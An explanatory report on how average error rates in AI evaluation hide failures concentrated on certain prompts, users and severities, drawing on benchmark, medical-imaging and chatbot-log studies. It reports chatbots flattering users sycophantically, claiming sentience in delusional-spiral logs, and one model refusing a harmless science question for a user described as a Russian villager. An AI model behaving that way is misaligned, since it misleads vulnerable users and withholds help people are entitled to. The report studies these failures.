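# Heavy-tailed failures and what average error rates hide in AI evaluation

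## What does an average error rate measure?

To judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system, developers and outside testers usually run it on a set of test cases and count how many of its outputs fail. A failure might be a wrong sum, an invented legal citation, a missed fracture on an X-ray, or working instructions for making a poison, depending on the purpose of the test. The average error rate is the share of outputs that fail. A tester might report that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has an error rate of 0.1% over several thousand questions, and a company may weigh that one figure when deciding whether to release the model.

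The average error rate is a good guide to how many failures to expect in total, as long as future requests resemble the test. But it can be the same whether 1,000 failures affect 1,000 different people or the same 100, and whether they are misspelled names or wrong drug doses, even though these are different problems.

### The average as a mean of probabilities

An error rate holds for a particular prompt distribution, which is the mix of requests the tester used to compute it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the chance that a fresh answer to prompt x fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability and reports that for many prompts it is below 1% but not zero. For example,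 a model that refuses a request on most attempts can sometimes give useful harmful instructions if a user keeps sending it.

The average error rate is the mean of p(x) over the prompt distribution:

average error rate = E[p(x)], with x drawn at random from the prompt distribution.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) write the quantity they estimate in this form in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Their prompt distribution gives equal weight to every variant that a template can generate from a school mathematics problem. They count a failure when a majority vote over several answers is wrong.

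Both parts of the formula can change without any change to the model. A different mix of requests can give a different average, and so can different settings, because p(x) depends on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example using temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions on a true/false test, so its average error rate is one half. If the temperature is then set to zero, the model always gives its more probable answer. It now gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time, but the average is still one half.

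An average error rate counts every failure as one, regardless of its severity, which is how bad the failure is on some scale. A tester could improve on this by giving each failure a severity score and averaging the scores, but the result would still be a single mean.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose 10,000 people each send a model 100 requests, for a million requests in all. Model A fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails 10% of the time on requests from 1% of users and never fails for anyone else.

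Each model makes about 1,000 errors. With Model A, each user has a probability of 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, of getting through 100 requests without an error. The other 9.5% of users, roughly 950 people, get at least one error, and nearly all of them get exactly one. With Model B, the errors fall on 100 people, who get about ten each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in a million requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
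| Users who meet at least one error | about 950 | 100 |
| Errors per affected user | nearly always 1 | about 10 |
| Expected failures in a test of 10,000 random prompts, one answer each | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a prompt that failed once fails again | 0.1% | 10% |

In the usual kind of test, the tester draws each prompt independently and at random from the traffic and grades one answer to it. Model A has a 0.1% chance of failing on each draw. Model B has the same chance, because a prompt has a 1% chance of coming from an affected user, and the answer then has a 10% chance of failing. Both models therefore produce a series of independent failures at a rate of 0.1%. The two series have the same probability distribution, so nobody can tell the models apart using any statistic computed from the results.

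A bigger test does not help distinguish Model A from Model B. Testers often report an error rate with a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Miller treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger population of possible questions. When each question has one answer, right or wrong, the standard error is √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the average and n the number of questions, and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The formula uses only m and n, so ten failures in 10,000 prompts give either model an interval of about 0.04% to 0.16%, though the formula is only an approximation with so few failures. A thousand failures in a million prompts narrow the interval to between 0.094% and 0.106%, but it is still the same for both models.

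The tester can tell the two models apart by repeating the prompts that failed. Suppose the tester collects 50 more answers to each of the ten, or 500 in total. Model A would fail on about one in a thousand of these answers, so the tester would most likely see no failures or one. Model B would fail about 50 times.

The same point has an algebraic form, which Miller gives and which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies to a large number of model comparisons. The variance of a single graded answer has two parts:

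total variance = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))].

The first term is the variation between prompts, since some are harder than others. The second is the variation between repeated answers to one prompt. For Model A, the first term is zero and the second is 0.000999. For Model B, they are 0.000099 and 0.0009, which also sum to 0.000999. A tester who collects one answer per prompt can estimate only the sum, but collecting several makes it possible to estimate each term separately. Wang separates the terms to make evaluations more precise. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, the variation between answers typically exceeded the variation between questions, and averaging over repeated answers removes much of the variation between answers.

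The other way to tell Model A from Model B is to record more about each prompt than its text. If the hundred affected users all write in the same language, and the tester has recorded the language of every request, counting failures by language immediately identifies Model B. A stratum is a defined part of the prompt distribution, such as one language, subject or group of users, that a tester samples and reports separately. Recording only user names also helps. Among ten failures, the chance that at least two come from the same user is 37% for Model B and less than 1% for Model A.

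### The same pattern in measured models

Real models are less tidy than either of these two, but their average error rates also don't show how many prompts can fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe; in a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% were. The number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A second model, Gemma 3n E4B, stayed at 0.63% in both runs while its count of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed more than half of the prompts that failed in the larger run. An automated grader judged the answers and agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200, so the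 larger counts may include a few prompts whose only answer marked unsafe was a grading mistake.

Whether this matters depends on what the user needs. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from several benchmarks, wrote each in several equivalent wordings, and measured the share of wordings that a model answered correctly. They then compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two percentage points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, one model was better at answering at least one of five wordings correctly, and the other was better at answering all five correctly. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test. Their averages differed by at most 0.1 points, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead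 on answering all five wordings correctly and 9.3 points behind on answering at least one correctly.

With two attempts, the chance of at least one success and the chance of two successes always add up to twice the average success rate. So if two models have the same average and one is more likely to succeed at least once, it is less likely to succeed twice, by the same amount.

Faghih and colleagues also found that, on a test of common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same wording of a question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two answers to different wordings of the same question. A tester who repeats one wording learns p(x) only for that wording, and users who phrase the question their own way will see more variation.

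### Prompts, people and severity

An average can hide concentration over prompts, concentration over people, and severity. Model B shows the first two together, but either can occur without the other. A system might always fail on one kind of request in a thousand, a kind that every user is equally likely to send. Its p(x) is either 0 or 1, so its failures could hardly be more concentrated over prompts. Yet its errors are spread across users exactly as Model A's are: about 950 people encounter an error, nearly all of them only once. Failures can also be concentrated over people but not over prompts, as when a model fails at the same low rate on everything and one customer sends most of the traffic.

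An average error rate doesn't depend on how severe the errors are. If one of Model A's 1,000 errors is recommending a fatal dose and the rest are spelling mistakes, the rate is still 0.1%.

The tail of a distribution is its extreme end. In this report, that means the prompts most likely to cause a failure or the failures that do the most harm. The term "heavy tail" has a stricter statistical meaning, and showing that failures or harm are concentrated in a few cases is not enough to establish that a distribution has a heavy tail.

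### Where the concern came from

Two lines of work, on face analysis and on medical images, made the problem widely known before language models were in general use.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to include reasonable numbers of women and men with lighter and darker skin. The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. For darker-skinned women they were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, while no system exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and between 61% and 72% of each system's errors. Some of the African portraits were of poorer quality, but the same pattern appeared in the South African portraits alone,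 where resolution was comparable to the European ones and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

The average also depends heavily on the mix of cases. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men were 59.4%. If IBM's error rate for each of the four groups stayed the same, its average error rate on that mix would be about 5%, less than half of the 12.1% on the parliamentary portraits.

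*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and reported that all three companies in the first audit had responded within seven months by releasing new versions. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%, but 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women.

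In medical data, the groups that matter may not be labeled. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term hidden stratification for data with unrecognized subsets of cases on which a model may do badly. In their clearest example, a radiologist reviewed a model's mistakes on chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model had a 0.87 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, a standard measure of performance. That figure was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain made up 80% of the positive cases and had already been treated. The model's errors were concentrated among the untreated patients, whose condition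 can kill them. The missing drain may not fully explain the gap, because small untreated collapses are subtle and radiologists miss them too.

In a second example, a model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The lower figure rests on about four misses, and any test set divided into small enough groups will have some with high or low accuracy by luck. The study tested for this on everyday images sorted into 20 broad categories, each with five finer ones. Randomly shuffling the finer labels reduced the variation in accuracy between groups by 66% on average, so luck could not explain most of the original variation.

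They also tried to find hidden groups automatically by clustering cases according to the model's internal representations. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed to separate the known groups on a set of bone and joint X-rays.

*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) later proposed a method for finding and reducing such gaps when nobody has labeled the subclasses. In pathology, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate evaluation on relevant subsets, such as patient groups and scanner types, and describes this as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. It also notes that the data must then include the information that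 identifies each subset. Often the data lack this information. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes medical imaging failures that do not correspond to the patient and scanner records developers have, and notes that the usual methods for protecting the worst-served group assume such records are available.

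## Do errors cluster on particular prompts?

Even without labels for the groups on which a model fails, a tester can look for a pattern by writing many versions of one problem and checking which ones the model gets wrong. Kim and colleagues did this with school mathematics, where models now make very few errors on ordinary tests.

### One problem in 100,000 versions

Each of their nine templates is a word problem with blanks for names, objects and numbers, and filling them in every possible way gives about 100,000 variants. They tested three models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open math model; gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort; and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. For each variant, they took a majority vote over K answers and counted a failure if the vote was wrong or tied.

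In three cases, most of a model's failures had the same value in the same blank:

- In a problem about mixing sugar and water in a given ratio, 86% of Qwen's failures had a 1 as the water part of the ratio. That blank has 15 possible values, so only about 7% of the variants have a 1 there.
- In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures had 2/7 as the fraction of balls that are blue, which is one of 31 possible fractions.
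- In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures had a field of 35 hectares or square yards, one of nine possible sizes.

The names and drinks in the problems made little difference.

In one variant of the juggling problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The model correctly works out that there are 84 golf balls, then gives 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. It repeats this kind of mistake from one answer to the next, but rarely fails with other fractions. Qwen misreads its problem and converts cups of water into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't ask for. It also uses 16 teaspoons to a cup, when a US cup holds 48. On the project's web page, Kim, Gu and colleagues say they know of no prior reason for the pattern. A tester choosing strata in advance would probably not have picked "fractions equal to 2/7".

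To measure how concentrated the failures are, Kim and colleagues use total variation distance. For a blank with m possible values, let p_i be the share of failures that have value i. If failures fell evenly, every share would be 1/m. The distance is

½ Σ |p_i − 1/m|,

which is the share of failures that would have to move to a different value to make the distribution even. It is 0 when failures are spread evenly, and it reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/m, when they all have the same value. For example, when 81% of failures have one of nine values and no other value has more than its even share, the distance is 0.81 − 0.11 = 0.70.

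Across the 17 combinations of model and template with reported distances, the largest distance for any blank ranged from 0.208 to 0.983, with a median of 0.867. The table shows six of these combinations, using the largest number of votes tried.

| Model and problem | Failure rate | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 0.983 |
| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.020% | 0.940 |
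| gpt-oss, juggling | 0.034% | 0.895 |
| gpt-oss, dice | 1.89% | 0.699 |
| Qwen, popcorn | 4.47% | 0.339 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.59% | 0.208 |

The failures in the first row are about as concentrated as possible. In the harvest problem, only the blank for the number of fruits per unit of area has enough values to reach 0.983, which is its maximum. The blank for the size of the field also reached its maximum, 0.889. So practically every failure left after voting involved the same multiplication, 35 × 43. One variant in 540 contains that multiplication, so a failure rate of 0.095% means that Gemini still got about half of those variants wrong.

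Failures were usually more concentrated where they were rarer, but the distance also tends to be larger when there are few failures. Qwen's failure rate on the sugar problem implies only about 20 failures across all the variants. If 20 failures fell at random on a blank with 50 values, most values would have no failures, and the distance would be about 0.67. The reported 0.940 is well above that, but a distance of 0.6 from so few failures would not be evidence of concentration.

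Kim and colleagues could not include the nine most reliable of the 27 combinations because these had no failures. Their failure rates are probably below 0.00053%, but we don't know whether the failures that remain would cluster. The three models are also small, and real users don't send 100,000 versions of one problem with every number equally likely. Someone who runs a 35-hectare farm might see the harvest error often, while most people would never see it.

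### What voting removes

The number of answers in a majority vote affects how concentrated the failures look. Suppose a model has 1,000 prompts on which it is wrong one time in ten, and another 10 on which it is wrong nine times in ten. If it answers each prompt once, it makes about 109 errors, and the 10 bad prompts account for 9 of them, or 8%. With a majority vote over five answers, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time on each of the 1,000 prompts, so they produce about 9 errors. The 10 bad prompts still produce about 10, which is now 54% of the total. With 15 answers, they account for more than 99%, because voting removes most of the occasional errors and leaves the ones the model makes nearly every time.

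In most of the templates, using more votes lowered the failure rate but raised the largest distance. When Kim and colleagues went from 4 votes to 16, Qwen's failure rate on the sugar problem fell from 0.295% to 0.020%, and the largest distance rose from 0.752 to 0.939. Some of the drop comes from ties, which count as failures and are more common in small votes. In the popcorn problem, voting made little difference to the distance for either Qwen or Gemini.

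The 86%, 82% and 81% figures therefore apply to a model whose answers have gone through a vote. Most people who use a chatbot get a single answer, which can include random slips. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that failures in single answers follow a less consistent pattern. Their method relies on a consistent pattern to estimate rare failure rates from fewer answers, so they expect it to work less well on single answers.

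### Easy questions for the strongest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about current models. It is a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout.

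Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the questions in a family, those five scored 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. When success on any of several tries was enough, all five scored 100%. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least consistent.

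Any model that makes mistakes will score lower on the strict test, which requires it to succeed several times in a row, so the lower score doesn't show that errors cluster. For a given average, scattered errors lower the strict score more than clustered ones because they spoil more families. A model whose mistakes all fell in a few families would have a strict score close to its ordinary one.

The evidence for clustering is that visual perception accounted for 73% of models' wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. How strongly the 73% figure suggests clustering depends on the share of questions that test visual perception. If half of them did, the error rate on visual questions would be 2.7 times the rate on the others.

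These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in normal use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that are hard for models. They kept an original question only if at least one of 20 answers, four from each of five models, was wrong. They also required that a failure look absurd. This selects questions with a systematic problem, but it also includes some that a model got wrong by chance. If each model had a 3% chance of failing a question on each try, at least one of the 20 answers would be wrong 46% of the time.

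### Rewording the question

The templates change the numbers in a problem, and so its answer, but other researchers change only how a question is presented and keep the answer the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, odd spacing, stray punctuation and irrelevant context to questions from popular benchmarks, and used a language model to paraphrase them. An automated judge rated 99.8% of the altered questions it examined as keeping all the information needed to answer them. The judge was checked against human experts for the changes most likely to alter a question's meaning.

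The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is for the most damaging change of its type, so a typical change lowers accuracy by less.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with symbols | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
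| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing changes hurt every model by a similar amount, including the two commercial ones. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines did the most damage to Llama 3.1 8B and very little to GPT-5. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate, but it still lost 2.38 points to the worst word-level changes, compared with 2.79 without reasoning.

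Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Other studies have found larger effects. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reports that two 7-billion-parameter models became less accurate when a science test was paraphrased, and suggests they had partly memorized the original questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that accuracy changed under paraphrase, although the ranking of models mostly stayed the same. In *Brittlebench*, which also tests rougher changes, a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

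These averages don't show whether models fail the same questions under every wording. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance within each question as its form changes. The within-question share was about half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial models. It was more than half on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but less than half on the other four multiple-choice tests.

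The within-question figures are upper limits on the effect of wording. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so if it got one version right and another wrong, the cause could be the typo or chance. Claude ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. Faghih and colleagues repeated their questions, and in their example, rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more than twice as often as asking the same question again.

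### How much of the error is systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a systematic part and a random part. In the simplest case, where each attempt either passes or fails, this means splitting p(x) in two:

p(x) = p(x)² + p(x)(1 − p(x)).

The first term, which they call squared bias, is the systematic part of the error. The second term is the random part, the variation between repeated answers. A task that always fails has p(x) = 1, so all of its error is systematic. If p(x) is 0.1, the error splits into 0.01 systematic and 0.09 random. Over a whole test, they add up each part across the tasks and report the random part as a fraction of the total.

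They ran each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen 3 family. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and programming. The random fraction rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but even on the same question, answers that took longer than the median were more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend is noisy.

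Hägele and colleagues also averaged groups of up to 32 answers by o4-mini. The random part of the error fell in proportion to group size, while the systematic part stayed the same. The same effect made failures look more concentrated when Kim and colleagues used larger votes.

These results are consistent with errors clustering, because random errors can be concentrated too. All of Model B's errors come from 1% of users, but by this measure 90% of its error is random, because even those users' requests succeed nine times in ten. The affected users are easy to identify, but repeating a failed request would usually fix the problem.

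In one real example, Qwen answers a problem whose correct answer is exactly 25%. Of the first seven answers that Kim and colleagues print, three are right and four are wrong, and the wrong answers are all different, between 24.7 and 24.75. The errors come from one calculation, 319 divided by 1,276, but whether Qwen gets it wrong on a given attempt is partly luck.

Errors can also persist as votes are added without clustering on any one value. Gemini's failure rate on the popcorn problem fell only from 5.54% with 4 votes to 2.59% with 16, yet the failures were spread fairly evenly over the values of every blank. They might depend on combinations of values, which the distance for a single blank doesn't measure.

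Other templates had very different shares of persistent errors. Across the 13 combinations of model and template in which Qwen or Gemini had failures with 4 votes, the share remaining with 16 votes ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 35%. For Qwen, 70% of failures remained on the harvest problem and 7% on the sugar problem. Persistent errors probably make up a smaller share of the errors in single answers, since even 4 votes remove some slips.

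The *Brittlebench* results can be described in similar terms, with changes in wording in place of repeated attempts. If a model's average error rate is m, and a fraction r of the variance is within questions, then the inconsistent share of its error is r(1 − m). If r is one half and the error rate is 20%, then 40% of the error would change with the form of the question and 60% would be systematic. If r is one quarter and the error rate is 10%, the inconsistent share would be about 23%. Some of this inconsistency is chance, so wording explains less of the error than these figures suggest.

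Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions from MATH500, a set of competition problems. For the difference between two models' scores, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from variation between repeated answers. Questions that both models always get wrong don't affect this difference, so much of the systematic error disappears from the comparison.

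The share of error that is random therefore depends on the task and on what the tester varies. In Kim and colleagues' simple arithmetic tasks, about a third of the errors left after a small vote typically remained after a larger one, and most of those clustered on a few numbers. Hägele and colleagues found that random error made up a growing share on tasks that need long reasoning or many actions, so a second attempt is more likely to help there.

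## Do failures fall on particular subjects and users?

A benchmark can show which questions a model gets wrong, but not who asks such questions or how often. Companies that run chatbots can look for both in their own records. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

### Rates by subject

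They looked for conversations that could undermine a person's own judgment, which they call disempowerment potential. It takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude could lead the user to false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case, they do this systematically.
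- **Action distortion:** the user hands personal decisions to Claude. In a severe case, they do this for many decisions in different parts of their life.

A small model first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as coding help, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In validation tests, the screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating every conversation mild would meet it for all but the severe cases.

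Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

The rates by subject are much higher, partly because they include moderate cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with about 5% for society and culture, about 5% for healthcare and wellness, and less than 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher rates for the first three subjects, at 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%. Anthropic's figures for the separate forms imply an overall rate between 0.9% and 1.9%, so the rate for relationships was at least four times the average. The definitions explain some of this difference, since people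 rarely ask for moral judgments while fixing code.

All these figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

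Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) compares how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, across subjects. It covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

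Anthropic suggests that pushback from users is part of the reason. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere. But if pushback had the same effect on every subject, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point to the rate for relationships, and most of the gap would need another explanation.

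Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The test continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use.

### What users report

User complaints are a poor guide to these failures. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The rate fell below the baseline when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's moral judgments or sent messages it had written, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that trains a model on such ratings could therefore reward the behavior.

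In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many users had little opportunity to give one, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. In longer conversations, users gave no overt sign in 50% of the failures.

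Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still what Potts and Sudhof call invisible. No real users read these answers, so this part of the study can't show whether people would have complained.

### Conversations and people

At the rate Sharma and colleagues reported, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Those conversations could involve 76,000 different people, or far fewer people who have several each.

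This is the difference between Model A, whose errors were spread over all users, and Model B, whose errors fell on a few. The gap in how many users are affected grows with time. Suppose a million people each have 20 conversations a month, and 1 in 1,300 conversations is a failure. If everyone faces the same risk, failures reach about 1.5% of users in the first month and about 17% within a year. If all the failures happen to people whose conversations fail half the time, they reach about 0.15% of users in the first month and the same 0.15% after a year.

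To tell these cases apart, researchers need records that link a person's conversations over time. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation on its own. For its study of personal guidance, Anthropic filtered a sample of a million conversations for unique users, leaving about 639,000. The filtering stops heavy users from dominating the average, but it can't show whether the same people keep getting sycophantic answers.

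OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for both users and messages:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs. More than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, at that scale, the user rates amount to about 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

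These figures describe the users' state, not the model's failures. OpenAI estimates that an update reduced undesired responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't say what share of responses in ordinary use are still undesired.

The two columns give a rough idea of how often signs recur within a week. Potts and Sudhof cite 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, which is about 23 a week for each of 800 million users. At that volume, people who show signs of psychosis or mania send an average of about three messages with those signs a week, which could easily come from a single conversation. The figures don't show whether the same people appear every week, so the share of users with such signs over a year could be anywhere from 0.07% to 3.6%.

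*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) provides better evidence on individual users. It reports the share of each person's conversations that contained emotional cues, such as the user expressing affection or ChatGPT using a pet name, for about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most cues, the majority of users had them in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues were regular in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

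Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users seemed vulnerable or attached to Claude, so that potential is probably spread unevenly across users. Phang and colleagues' data cover only very heavy users and measure emotional cues, which aren't failures. Nobody has published how failures are distributed across the general population of users.

Outside researchers have less data to work with. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used to link conversations. It first discarded 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations to exclude shared networks, and it treats its results for individual users with caution. It also analyzed Microsoft Copilot records, which identify users more reliably through logins and cookies but are not public. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that power users dominate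 WildChat, which is another drawback for this purpose.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Failures were routine for these users. Many of them came from a support group, and all of them volunteered or had relatives who did, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

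Researchers at Stanford University replayed harmful conversations on other models and found that newer and larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, behaved much better in the replay than it had the first time. The researchers expected some improvement because they had selected conversations that went badly. The replay may also have lacked context, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Either way, what the user wrote doesn't fully explain the failures.

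### The same question from different users

Different people ask different questions, so records of real use can't easily show whether a model answers some people worse than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked models the same 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each one. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The table shows the percentage of science questions that three models, all now outdated, answered correctly in one of these experiments.

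| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude failed to give the correct answer 4.4% of the time without a biography and 30.7% of the time with the less educated Iranian's biography. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so most of its drop came from having a biography at all.

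Some of Claude's failures were refusals. In another experiment, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a user biography. One question was which bombs release far more of their energy as heat than conventional ones. Claude answered "nuclear" when there was no biography, but when the biography described a man from a Russian village, it refused to discuss the subject and suggested talking about fishing instead.

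The biographies are caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves this way. The results also depend on the exact wording. With two other biographies of less educated Iranians, Claude got about 80% of the science questions right instead of 69%. With this many comparisons, a few gaps will look significant by chance.

Later studies vary how the user writes, which is closer to real use. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used prompts in the writing styles of invented people and found that performance fell by up to 25% for those with less than a high school education. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that identity clues in a user's writing changed models' answers to factual questions about medicine, law and government benefits.

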